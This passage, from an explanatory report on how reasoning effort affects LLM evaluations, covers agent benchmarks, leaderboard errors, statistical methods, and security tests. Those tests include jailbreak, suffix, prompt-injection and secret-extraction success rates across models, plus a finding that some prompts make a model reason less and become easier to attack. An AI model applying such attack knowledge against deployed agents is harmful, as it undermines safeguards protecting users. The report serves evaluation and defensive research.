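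The number of model calls per task also varied widely. At its highest level, Astra averaged 23, Opus 5.5 averaged 82, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 250 while scoring only 20.7.

Ceiling effects can also hide differences between effort levels when the model works as an agent. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 at all five effort levels on two software tasks, and within each task every level got the same score. On one task that score was initially 29 of 31, but the two missing points came from errors in the researchers' checker, and every level scored 31 after they fixed it. The highest level still cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest on that task.

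### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The evidence that more reasoning usually makes agents worse is weaker than a widely cited result suggests. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks. Four of the models were run at two reasoning settings, which gave 36 comparisons across benchmarks and harnesses. Accuracy was equal or lower with more reasoning in 21 of them.

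The 21 include ties, although the paper's abstract describes the result as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", and Sun and colleagues repeat that description. If reasoning had no effect, about half of the untied comparisons would still come out lower by chance, and counting the ties would raise the total further. The result suggests that the gains were inconsistent, but it gives little reason to think that reasoning did harm.

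The 36 comparisons also mix two baselines. For three Claude models, Kapoor and colleagues compared no reasoning with a budget of 4,096 tokens, which their software called "high". For OpenAI's o4-mini, they compared low effort with high. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. On *Argo-Bench*, the GPT-6 and Claude models with several effort levels improved with each increase in effort.

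Some of the leaderboard's figures were also wrong. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found that the grader for an airline customer-service benchmark ran only when a conversation formally ended. One general-purpose harness often ended its conversations in another way, so the grader scored only 51% of them and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures. Grading them all raised that harness's accuracy from 30% to 43% on the 41 tasks Liu examined. The same error could make reasoning appear to improve performance if a reasoning setting changed how an agent ends a conversation, though Liu compared harnesses and did not test this.

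The cost figures had a different error. The leaderboard counted tokens exactly twice in 70 of 134 runs and correctly in 46. It listed one run of Claude Opus 4.1 with high reasoning at $149.98, but the true cost was $74.99. If the error affects only one of two reasoning settings, reasoning can look twice or half as expensive as it was. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the errors and added warnings in October 2026, but as of early November they had not corrected the published figures.

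## How does the baseline change the results of security evaluations?

In a security evaluation, a gain from reasoning can be good or bad for security, and the same model can appear safer or less safe depending on the baseline. Evaluators separately test whether reasoning makes a model harder to attack, whether it makes the model better at finding software flaws, and whether it makes the model's own code safer. The results can differ, so a general claim that reasoning is good for security is not very informative.

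| Outcome | Usual score | Meaning of a positive reasoning gain |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Robustness to attack | Attack success rate | Attacks succeed more often, which is worse |
| Finding software flaws | Share of tasks solved | The model is more capable, which helps defenders and attackers |
| Safety of generated code | Share of working code with a security flaw | The code is less safe, which is worse |

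Developers also report robustness on opposite scales. Anthropic publishes attack success rates in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 instead uses a robustness score, for which higher is better.

### Robustness in different models

In *Weakest Link in the Chain*, Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025) compared three reasoning models with three non-reasoning models from the same families. They used 35 automated tests, called probes, in seven categories, and ran each probe three times. An attack counted as successful only if the model fully complied. The table gives the average attack success rate for each group of models. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules, and a prompt injection is an instruction meant to override the ones the model should follow.

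| Category | Probes | Non-reasoning | Reasoning | Gain (points) |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Automated multi-step jailbreak | 1 | 30.8% | 63.0% | +32.1 |
| Suffix attack | 1 | 7.7% | 29.9% | +22.2 |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 17 | 37.6% | 41.5% | +3.9 |
| Terminal control codes | 2 | 49.4% | 53.2% | +3.8 |
| Prompt injection | 6 | 67.4% | 58.2% | −9.2 |
| Malware requests | 4 | 84.4% | 65.5% | −18.9 |
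| Script injection | 4 | 33.1% | 4.4% | −28.7 |

Across all 35 probes, attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time against the reasoning models and 45.5% against the non-reasoning models. Krishna and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models are slightly more robust on average. But almost half of the probes are role-play jailbreaks. If every category counts equally, the reasoning models are slightly less robust, with attacks succeeding 45.1% of the time against them and 44.4% against the non-reasoning models.

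The category averages also hide large differences between the three pairs. The next table gives the attack success rates for two categories, with the non-reasoning model first.

| Pair | Suffix attack | Script injection | Differences other than reasoning |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0% → 47.4% | 37.2% → 0.0% | Later training |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and QwQ-32B | 0.0% → 42.3% | 13.3% → 10.0% | Later training; the baseline specialises in programming |
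| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-Nemotron-Super-49B | 23.1% → 0.0% | 50.0% → 1.1% | Size (70B and 49B); Meta trained one and NVIDIA adapted the other |

The suffix attack worked much better on two of the reasoning models and failed completely on the third. If reasoning alone made models vulnerable to the attack, it should also have worked better on the reasoning model in the Llama pair. NVIDIA's additional training or the smaller size of its model could explain the exception. This category has only one probe, so the result might not hold for other attacks of the same kind.

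The script-injection result is more consistent, because the rate fell in all three pairs, though by only 3.3 points for Qwen. Krishna and colleagues suspect that the reasoning models learned in training to recognise these requests as dangerous. If so, the gain would come from safety training rather than from reasoning about the request, and a model might keep it with its reasoning switched off.

The Qwen baseline is specialised in programming, which may make it unusually willing to write any code a user asks for. It complied with 88.6% of malware requests, compared with 61.7% for QwQ-32B. A general-purpose Qwen model might have produced a smaller difference. The study is useful to someone choosing between these six models, but it can't isolate the effect of reasoning on robustness.

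### Robustness at different reasoning lengths

Two other studies varied the amount of reasoning within the same model, which removes the differences in size and training, but neither tested a model with no reasoning.

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini with different amounts of reasoning. When the attacker's goal was clearly defined, such as making the model answer an arithmetic problem incorrectly, the attack success rate often fell towards zero as reasoning increased. When the attacker requested harmful information, more reasoning often didn't clearly help. The researchers attribute this to ambiguity, since even people disagreed about which answers broke the rules.

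In one of the study's experiments, 40 people attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They found 20 successful prompts per level, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | Success rate of prompts found at other levels | Average attempts per successful attack |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
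| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

On the transferred prompts, level 5, the highest reasoning level, lowers the attack success rate by 17 points compared with level 1 but only 2 points compared with level 3. Reasoning therefore appears to help a lot or hardly at all, depending on the baseline. The 17-point difference may be too high because level 1 may have faced stronger attacks. The prompts tried at level 1 had all succeeded against higher levels, while those tried at level 5 had all succeeded against lower ones.

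Models are not always most vulnerable at their lowest reasoning level. In some of the arithmetic tests, attacks on o1-mini failed when it did very little reasoning, succeeded more often when it did somewhat more, and failed again when it did a lot. Zaremba and colleagues think that with very little reasoning, the model lacked the computation to do what the attacker wanted. A non-reasoning baseline could therefore look robust only because it can't carry out the attacker's request.

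Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested 12 models with published weights and 7 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model a reasoning budget of 100 to 16,000 tokens. If the model reached its budget, the software ended the reasoning and prompted the model for a final answer. If the model stopped early, the software prompted it to continue.

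The tests covered prompt injection, attempts to extract a secret from the model's instructions, and harmful requests. Robustness here is the share of attacks that failed. Wu and colleagues first scored only the final answer, as if the reasoning were hidden from the attacker, and then scored only the reasoning. These are some of their approximate results:

| Text scored | Test | Model | Robustness, 100 tokens | Robustness, 16,000 tokens |
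| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Final answer | Prompt injection | QwQ-32B | 35% | 75% |
| Final answer | Secret extraction | QwQ-32B | 60% | 80% |
| Final answer | Harmful requests | Qwen3-8B | 70% | 70% |
| Reasoning | Prompt injection | R1-Qwen-14B | 90% | Below 20% |

When the reasoning was hidden, these results agree with OpenAI's. More reasoning improved robustness to attacks that conflict with a clear instruction but made little difference to robustness to harmful requests. When the reasoning was exposed, more reasoning made every test result worse. R1-Qwen-14B's robustness to secret extraction fell by roughly 60 points, and robustness to harmful requests fell by 20 to 40 points across the models.

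The fall with exposed reasoning follows largely from the scoring. A run fails if forbidden text appears anywhere in the reasoning, so a longer text has more chances to fail. If each token has at least a probability *p* of being forbidden, whatever came before it, then over *L* tokens:

probability of at least one failure ≥ 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*

If *p* were one in 10,000, a made-up value for illustration, this would give 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The increase doesn't require the model to become more willing to help the attacker.

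How much this matters in practice depends on the attack. A secret that appears in exposed reasoning has leaked, even if the final answer omits it. But Wu and colleagues note that an attacker using prompt injection usually cares only about the final output, so the sharp fall for R1-Qwen-14B is less worrying than it looks.

Hiding the reasoning does not remove the risk entirely. When Wu and colleagues simulated a model that could call tools while reasoning, the robustness of a Phi-4 reasoning model fell from 100% to about 87% as its budget rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. They also describe a competition in which people got both o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their hidden reasoning at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

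The 100-token condition is a doubtful substitute for no reasoning. Su and colleagues found that models could do much worse when their reasoning was interrupted than when they answered directly. If the same is true of robustness, QwQ-32B might resist more than 35% of injections when it answers directly, and the 40-point improvement would overstate the benefit of reasoning. Checking this would require running the model without reasoning.

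### Claude with thinking on and off

Anthropic's 2026 system cards compare results with thinking on and off for several hybrid models, using the same prompt-injection tests. In these tests, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working as an agent. The table, taken from the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, gives the share of attempts that succeeded without additional safeguards. Anthropic also retested older models for that card.

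| Model | Setting | Thinking off | Thinking on | Gain (points) |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 17.44% | 7.03% | −10.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Computer use | 6.21% | 7.14% | +0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser | 17.8% | 31.5% | +13.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Coding | 0.29% | 0.31% | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Computer use | 6.04% | 2.25% | −3.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Browser | 1.01% | 0.93% | −0.08 |
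| Claude Opus 5 | Coding | 0.41% | 0.56% | +0.15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Computer use | 0.39% | 0.54% | +0.15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser | 4.30% | 3.70% | −0.60 |

For Opus 4.8, thinking cuts the success rate of attacks by more than half in coding but nearly doubles it in the browser. The baseline has the same weights, so differences between models cannot explain these changes. The effect of reasoning on robustness therefore depends on the kind of work, even for one model, although the attacks also differ between the two settings and may explain part of the difference.

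A model's headline figure also depends on whether thinking is on. VentureBeat reported that attackers hijacked Anthropic's browser agent 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged. That figure is for Opus 4.8 with thinking on, and it would have been 17.8% with thinking off.

Extended reasoning barely changes Opus 5's results because few attacks succeed in either mode. This is a floor effect, and harder attacks might reveal a difference. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation at test time improves robustness more in models that are already robust. This could explain some of the disagreement between studies, but Opus 5's scores are too close to zero to test it.

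#### Attempts, scenarios and safeguards

Whether thinking appears to help can depend on whether successful attacks are counted by attempt or by scenario. In computer use, thinking slightly raised the share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.8, but it lowered the number of scenarios in which attackers succeeded at least once from 9 to 7 of 14. With only 14 scenarios, neither result is strong evidence. The larger effects on Opus 4.8 appear in both measures. Counted by scenario, thinking reduced successful attacks from 38 to 23 of 40 in coding and raised them from 60 to 81 of 129 in browser use.

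Giving the attacker more attempts can also hide a difference between results with and without extended thinking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a computer-use test of the older Sonnet 4.5. With one attempt, the attack success rate was 41.8% with extended thinking and 19.0% without it, a difference of 22.8 points. With 200 attempts, it was 92.9% in both modes.

Safeguards outside the model can make the choice of mode almost irrelevant. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, the success rate of browser attacks on Opus 4.8 was 0.08% with or without thinking. The 13.7 points that thinking alone adds therefore matter little to a company that deploys the model with these safeguards, but they still matter to developers who build their own browser agents.

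#### Results that change between models

A second test, run by the security company Gray Swan, measures the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 100 attempts, averaged over 19 scenarios. The result for Opus 4.6 comes from that model's card, and the others come from Anthropic's May 2026 card for Opus 4.8.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Gain (points) |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 21.7% | +6.9 |
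| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.7% | 15.9% | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.8% | 6.0% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.4% | 9.6% | −4.8 |

Thinking made two of the models easier to attack and two harder. Anthropic warned that this test had become noisy for recent models and later stopped using it, so the individual gains deserve little weight.

Anthropic could not explain the result for Opus 4.6. It had no access to the test scenarios and did not see the same pattern in the model's other prompt-injection results. It also said the result differed from those of earlier Claude models, which had been more robust with thinking. But the same card has several counterexamples among the earlier models. One is Sonnet 4.5 in computer use. Another is Opus 4.5, against which browser attacks succeeded 6.40% of the time with extended thinking and 5.06% without it.

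The Opus 4.6 card also labels its baseline unclearly. Its tables compare "extended thinking" with "standard thinking". The text uses "standard thinking" to mean that extended thinking is off, but readers could take the label to mean a moderate amount of reasoning.

### Always-on models in the same tables

The comparison isn't available for models whose thinking users can't switch off. The Opus 5 card lists only "with thinking" results for Claude Mythos 5, whose attack success rates were 0.45% in coding, 0.82% in computer use and 29.7% in the browser. The browser figure is close to Opus 4.8's 31.5% with thinking on. Opus 4.8 was much less vulnerable with thinking off, but the card doesn't show whether the same would be true of Mythos 5.

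Some tables combine the two kinds of model in a single column. One test in the Opus 5 card measures how often models refuse harmful computer-use tasks. Anthropic averages the results with thinking on and off for Opus and Sonnet models, but uses only the results with thinking on for Mythos 5.

| Model | Refusal rate | Conditions included |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.75% | Average of thinking on and off |
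| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.71% | Thinking on |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.68% | Average of thinking on and off |

Opus 5 would still be ahead of Mythos 5 in a matched comparison. Its rates with thinking on and off average 93.75%, and the rate with thinking off can't exceed 100%, so the rate with thinking on must be at least 87.5%. Sonnet 5 is only about one point behind Mythos 5, so a modest difference between Sonnet 5's two rates could reverse their order.

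Anthropic follows a different rule in the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. On a test of social bias, it turns thinking off for models that allow this and leaves it on for the rest. When the question contained enough information to answer it, Mythos 5.1 was right 89.9% of the time with thinking on, and Opus 5 was right 82.1% of the time with thinking off. The 7.8-point difference may therefore come partly from thinking.

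Some comparisons avoid this mismatch by turning thinking on for every model. On a newer Gray Swan test in the Opus 5 card, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Because thinking was on throughout, these figures can't show how much of Claude's advantage comes from it. The models from other companies may also have had extra safeguards, which would make them look more robust than they are on their own.

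### Finding software flaws

A model that scores higher on flaw-finding tests could help programmers repair software or help attackers break into it. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin et al., 2026) measures one part of the ability to find flaws. It gives an agent the source code of a real program and asks for an input that makes the program reach a particular point in the code. The agent can check how close it has come in one version of the test, but gets no feedback in the other.

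Shi and colleagues ran GLM-5.1, a model from Z.ai, at three effort levels on the same 60 tasks.

| Effort | Solved with feedback | Solved without feedback |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Low | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Medium | 28.3% | 3.3% |
| High | 38.3% | 18.3% |

High effort scores 13.3 points (eight tasks) above low effort with feedback and 11.7 points (seven tasks) above it without feedback. There is no run with reasoning off, so the table doesn't measure the step from no reasoning to some, which was the largest in the maze study. Each task ran only once per setting, so chance could account for part of the gains from high effort, and could easily account for the fall from four tasks to two between low and medium effort without feedback.

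Feedback made a larger difference than effort. The agent solved 25.0% of the tasks at low effort with feedback, compared with 18.3% at high effort without it. Testing ideas against the program can apparently make up for some missing reasoning, as it may have done for the terminal agents in the previous section.

The main results of *SWE-Test* use each model's default effort. In that run, GLM-5.1 solved 23.3% of the tasks with feedback and 1.7% without, both lower than its scores at low effort. The default may involve very little reasoning, or the results may vary considerably between runs. Either way, the default score is a poor estimate of what the model can do. With feedback, GLM-5.1 ranks last of the seven models tested with the same agent software, but its high-effort score would have put it third. The other six models also ran at their defaults, so raising GLM-5.1's effort alone would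 not give a fair ranking.

*CT0*, the study of hacking skills described in the first section, has a baseline with reasoning off. However, it uses different models and tasks, so its results can't fill in the missing row for GLM-5.1.

### Writing secure code

A model that is good at finding security flaws may still write code that contains them. *SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested six reasoning models on 173 programming tasks from two benchmarks, and counted working code as insecure if it failed a security test. Between 13.2% and 35.6% of the working answers were insecure on one benchmark, and between 42.6% and 61.3% on the other.

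These figures show that reasoning models often write insecure code, but they don't show whether reasoning helps, because the study has no results with reasoning off. Comparing results with reasoning on and off is possible for at least two of the six models. Lei and colleagues switched reasoning off in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and Gemma 4 26B returned no reasoning tokens by default in *ENGTRACE*. The comparison is not possible for some other models, such as GLM-5.3, which Han and colleagues note has no option to disable reasoning.

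Their analysis of the reasoning gives some indirect evidence. The models usually drafted the code while reasoning, so they could review it before answering. But when the reasoning mentioned security, between 5.4% and 61.1% of the answers were still insecure, depending on the model and benchmark. The reasoning usually mentioned security at least as often before secure answers as before insecure ones. This is consistent with a benefit from thinking about security, but it could also mean that some tasks make both the risk and the solution obvious.

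Specific warnings seem to help more than the model's own review. When an automatic checker detected a possible flaw in the draft, the researchers' software inserted a warning into the reasoning. On tasks where two of the models had previously written insecure code, the share of answers that were both secure and working rose from below 15% to between 72.8% and 98.1%. Reasoning was on in both conditions, so the increase comes from the warnings rather than from turning reasoning on.

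A future comparison of modes would also need care with the score, because reasoning can change how many answers work at all. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model attempts 100 tasks in each mode:

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Working answers | 50 | 80 |
| Working but insecure | 20 | 28 |
| Insecure share of working answers | 40% | 35% |
| Working and secure | 30 | 52 |

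The insecure share falls by 5 points, but the model produces eight more pieces of working code with a flaw. Someone who deploys every working answer would end up with a larger number of both vulnerable and secure programs, which the insecure share alone does not show.

### Risks for safety decisions

A weak baseline can lead a company to rely too much on reasoning for protection. The results for QwQ-32B might suggest that long reasoning prevents 40 of every 100 prompt injections. If much of that difference comes from interrupting the baseline, the real protection is smaller, and a company that omitted other safeguards because of the result would be taking a risk it hadn't measured.

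When evaluators test dangerous abilities, the same error makes restrictions on reasoning look more effective than they are. Suppose that with reasoning off, an agent finds few security flaws because the software cuts off its answers or limits its steps. An evaluator might conclude that blocking high-effort reasoning would remove most of the danger, but an attacker could recover much of the ability by giving the agent feedback and more attempts. The feedback results in *SWE-Test* make this a realistic concern.

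Testing only at low effort understates what the model can do. An evaluator who tested GLM-5.1 without feedback at low effort would record a success rate of 6.7%, while a user could get 18.3% by choosing high effort. If a developer's safety policy required extra precautions above 10%, the developer would wrongly clear the model based on the low-effort test. This decision depends on the score at the strongest setting an attacker could use, even if the gain from reasoning is small.

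Whether thinking makes a model more or less vulnerable depends on the kind of work. Testing Opus 4.8 only with thinking off would understate its vulnerability in the browser by 13.7 points, and testing it only with thinking on would understate its vulnerability in coding by 10.4 points. An evaluator who wants to find the worst case has to test both modes on each kind of work.

An attacker may also be able to change how much a model reasons. Zaremba and colleagues found that some prompts could make o1-mini reason less and so become easier to attack, while o1-preview was much more resistant to these prompts. A robustness score measured at high effort may therefore not hold if an attacker can make the model reason as little as it would at low effort. Developers can at least monitor for unusually short reasoning.

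## How should a comparison be designed, analysed and reported?

An evaluator should run both conditions on the same questions, compare the results question by question, and publish the score at every effort level. The steps, in order, are:

1. State the question that the comparison should answer.
2. Choose the baseline that answers it.
3. Keep everything else the same, and record whatever has to differ.
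4. Run both conditions on the same questions, during the same period.
5. Calculate the difference on each question, and the uncertainty from those differences.
6. Report the whole effort ladder, with token counts.

Official guidance supports much of this procedure. *Best Practice* (2026), from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to settle their objective first and to report reasoning effort alongside the results. It gives no advice on choosing a non-reasoning baseline. NIST, the US standards agency, takes a similar approach in a draft guide, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026. The draft begins with objectives and ends with analysis and reporting.

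### Choosing the baseline before seeing the scores

A buyer choosing between low and medium effort needs low effort as the baseline, while a researcher measuring what reasoning contributes needs the same model with reasoning off. On the maze test, GPT-5.4 gained 6 points over the first baseline and 79 over the second.

The choice of baseline strongly affects the measured gain, so an evaluator who chooses it after seeing the scores can pick whichever gain suits the argument. Preregistration prevents this. As NAAIMES describes it, the evaluators document, review and approve the experiments before working with the model. The plan should name the main comparison, the number of questions, the output limit and the treatment of missing answers. Moon's study of Claude Sonnet 5 fixed all of these in advance.

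### What to hold fixed

Both runs should use the same model version, questions, prompt, tools, grader and number of attempts. They should also use the same hosting company, because NAAIMES warns that hosts can serve the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision. Claude models should run at the same effort level, and agent tests should have the same limits on steps and spending.

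If the baseline runs on Monday and the reasoning condition on Friday, a service fault on one of those days will look like an effect of reasoning. Running both conditions close together on each question, in random order, avoids this.

#### Temperature

The GPT-6 models that can run without reasoning accept a temperature setting only when reasoning is off. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. When these models reason at their default effort, UK AISI's Inspect drops the setting and logs a warning, so a script that sets temperature to 0 in both conditions will apply it only to the baseline.

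Lowering the sampling temperature can change the baseline's score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between one third and 1 across the questions. At a temperature of 1, the model scores 67% on average. At 0, it always gives its more likely answer, so it gets every question where its chance was above one half and scores 75%. The same model's baseline score has risen by 8 points, and the measured gain from reasoning has shrunk by the same amount. If the model's more likely answer were wrong on most questions, its score would fall instead.

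Leaving the temperature unset in both conditions avoids this. An evaluator who needs a baseline at temperature 0 to match older results should also run one at the default and report both.

#### Output limits

Reasoning counts toward the output limit, so a tight limit penalises the reasoning run even if both conditions have the same limit. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens when first using its reasoning models. Anthropic suggests starting at 64,000 for Claude Opus 5 at its two highest effort levels. Moon set the limit at 64,000 tokens for every model, and none of the 360 calls in the main test ran out.

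A token limit can also turn reasoning on in the baseline. In *Gpt-5.4 ignores reasoning_effort="none" when max_completion_tokens is used*, a user reports that GPT-5.4 with effort set to none produced no reasoning tokens until the request included a limit of 100 tokens, and then used all 100 for reasoning. This is one person's report and OpenAI may have fixed the fault, but it is a good reason to check that the baseline produces no reasoning tokens with the limit in place.

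Some answers will still be missing, and the evaluator should record why. Moon sorted every call into five categories: correct, wrong, no answer because the model reached the limit, no answer for another reason, and service failure.

#### Prompts

Asking for step-by-step work changes the baseline more than it changes the reasoning condition. The request can turn the baseline's direct answer into a visible chain of thought, whereas a model with reasoning on has usually done that work already. The measured gain from reasoning will therefore usually be smaller than with a prompt that asks only for the answer.

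An evaluator can test an answer-only prompt and a step-by-step prompt, each with and without extended reasoning, which takes four runs. If that is too expensive, the research question should determine which prompt to use. An answer-only prompt suits a study of what any working adds, and a step-by-step prompt suits a study of what extended reasoning adds to visible working.

Evaluators may instead want to compare each condition at its best, with a prompt tuned for it. They should tune on different questions from the ones they report results on, as NAAIMES advises. It suggests putting 70% to 80% of the questions in the tuning set, so a small benchmark of 200 questions would keep only 40 to 60 for the final result. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more.

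### Analysing the pairs

Suppose, in an invented example, that a model answers 200 questions. It gets 60% right without reasoning and 70% with it.

| | Right with reasoning | Wrong with reasoning | Total |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Right without reasoning | 110 | 10 | 120 |
| Wrong without reasoning | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

Reasoning gained 30 questions and lost 10. For the paired analysis, give each question a difference *d* of +1 if reasoning gained it, −1 if reasoning lost it and 0 if nothing changed. Then:

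mean of *d* = (30 − 10) ÷ 200 = 0.10

variance of *d* = (30 + 10) ÷ 200 − 0.10² = 0.19

standard error = √(0.19 ÷ 200) = 0.0308

95% interval = 10 ± 1.96 × 3.08 = 10 ± 6.0 points

The true gain is therefore plausibly anywhere from 4 to 16 points. (Miller's version of the formula divides by 199 instead of 200 when calculating the variance, which gives ± 6.1.)

An evaluator who treated the two runs as independent would use only the two scores:

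variance = 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.45

standard error = √(0.45 ÷ 200) = 0.0474

95% interval = 10 ± 1.96 × 4.74 = 10 ± 9.3 points

The second interval is too wide because it does not account for the same questions tending to be easy or hard in both conditions. If the two runs were unrelated, reasoning would gain about 56 questions and lose about 36, which is far more switching than the table shows. The independent analysis would need about 474 questions in each condition to reach ± 6.0 points. With 100 questions in the same proportions, the intervals would be ± 8.5 and ± 13.1, and only the paired one would exclude zero.

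A report should include the numbers of questions gained and lost, because readers can't calculate the paired interval from the two scores alone. If it doesn't, they can estimate the interval with a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), which found that the standard error of a paired difference was close to that of a single model's score across many benchmarks and pairs of models. For the baseline in the example, that standard error is √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 200), or 3.5 points, which gives a 95% interval of ± 6.8 points. The rule may be less accurate for two settings of the same model, because Wang compared different models.

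The same quantities help an evaluator decide how many questions to use. Miller gives a formula for the number *n* needed to detect a true gain *δ* four times out of five, when each question runs once per condition:

*n* = 7.85 × (variance of *d*) ÷ *δ*²

With a variance of 0.19, detecting a gain of 5 points takes about 600 questions. The 200 questions in the example are enough to reliably detect only gains of about 8.6 points or more. Many agent benchmarks have fewer than 100 tasks, so a null result from one of them is weak evidence against small gains.

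### Repeated calls and related questions

Models give different answers to the same question on different calls, so evaluators often ask each question several times. Answers to the same question are not independent, because they share that question's difficulty. If the evaluator in the example asked each question five times in each condition, treating the results as 1,000 separate pairs would shrink the interval from ± 6.0 to ± 2.7 points. But if the model gave the same answer to a question every time, the extra calls would add no information, and the interval should stay at ± 6.0.

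Resampling whole questions, a version of a method known as the bootstrap, handles this correctly. Moon had 30 problems with five calls each per condition, and proceeded as follows:

1. Average the five calls on each problem.
2. Draw 30 problems at random from the 30, allowing repeats, and keep all the calls that belong to each problem drawn.
3. Calculate the score, or the difference between conditions, for that draw.
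4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

For Sonnet 5 with effort omitted, which scored 91.3%, this gave an interval of 81.3% to 98.7%. Treating the 150 calls as independent would have given an interval about half as wide, from about 86.8% to 95.8%.

The method has limits with so few problems. If something never happened in the sample, it never happens in the resampled data either, so both ends of the interval are zero. This happened with Moon's count of calls that reached the output limit, and Moon warns readers not to treat it as proof that such calls are impossible.

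Related questions cause the same problem as repeated calls. Examples are several questions about one passage, or the 15 versions of one template in *ENGTRACE*. The evaluator should resample the whole group, or add up the differences within each group before calculating the standard error:

standard error = (1 ÷ *n*) × √(sum over groups of (sum of (*d* − mean of *d*) in the group)²)

Miller found that correcting the standard error by grouping questions by passage tripled it on DROP, a reading test, and grouping translations of the same question almost doubled it on MGSM, a mathematics test in several languages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

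Repeated calls are still worthwhile because they reduce the uncertainty that comes from the model's randomness. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions (the size of GPQA Diamond), going from one call to ten in each condition lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to under 8. More calls can't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. Wang objects to running a benchmark several times and reporting the spread of the total scores as the error, because that spread leaves out this uncertainty.

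*evalci* (2026) describes free software for these paired and grouped calculations. NIST has proposed a more elaborate method, which estimates each question's difficulty together with the models' accuracy. NIST tested this method on 22 models and three benchmarks, and reports that it measured uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods. For a comparison of two settings, the paired calculation is easier to check and probably sufficient.

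### Comparing every effort level

Testing every effort level makes it more likely that a striking result will appear by chance. Four levels make six possible pairs, and the largest of the six differences will often look impressive even if effort has no effect. The simplest safeguard is to name one main comparison in advance and report the others as descriptive.

An evaluator who tests each of three higher levels against the baseline can divide the usual 5% error rate by three. This raises the multiplier in the confidence interval from 1.96 to 2.39 and, in the example, widens the interval from ± 6.0 to ± 7.4. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 questions and concluded that rankings are reliable only when the analysis both pairs the questions and corrects for the number of comparisons.

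### Models that always reason

If users can't switch a model's reasoning off, the report should call the comparison condition "lowest available effort" rather than "non-reasoning". It should name the effort level and give the average number of reasoning tokens. It should also give the share of questions on which the model used no reasoning tokens, because the average can combine many questions answered without reasoning and a few with long reasoning.

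A model tends to skip reasoning on questions it finds easy, so its score on answers with zero reasoning tokens is weak evidence of how it would do on the other questions without reasoning. Those answers therefore can't serve as a non-reasoning baseline.

#### Using an older sibling

Reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-6.1 Sol, but it can in GPT-6 Sol. An evaluator could estimate the gain from reasoning by subtracting GPT-6 Sol's score without reasoning from GPT-6.1 Sol's score with reasoning. This assumes that the two models would score the same with reasoning off. If they wouldn't, the estimated gain includes the difference between those scores.

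Models with an off setting show how well another model's score can serve as the baseline. On the mazes, GPT-5.5 gained 81 points from none to medium effort. Using GPT-5.4's score without reasoning as the baseline would have given a gain of 84 points, an error of only 3. The substitute worked because both models solved very few mazes without reasoning.

A smaller model from the same generation can be a much worse baseline. On AIME, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.3% of the problems without reasoning and GPT-5.6 Terra only 7.3%. Using Terra as the baseline for Sol would have overstated Sol's gain by 48 points. The older GPT-6 Sol is therefore probably a safer substitute for GPT-6.1 Sol than GPT-6.1 Terra is, although reasoning can be turned off in both substitutes.

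The evaluator can partly check the assumption by running both models at low effort. A large difference there suggests that they would also differ with reasoning off, but a small one is weaker evidence that they would perform similarly, since the two models may do different amounts of reasoning at the same effort level.

#### Extrapolating to zero tokens

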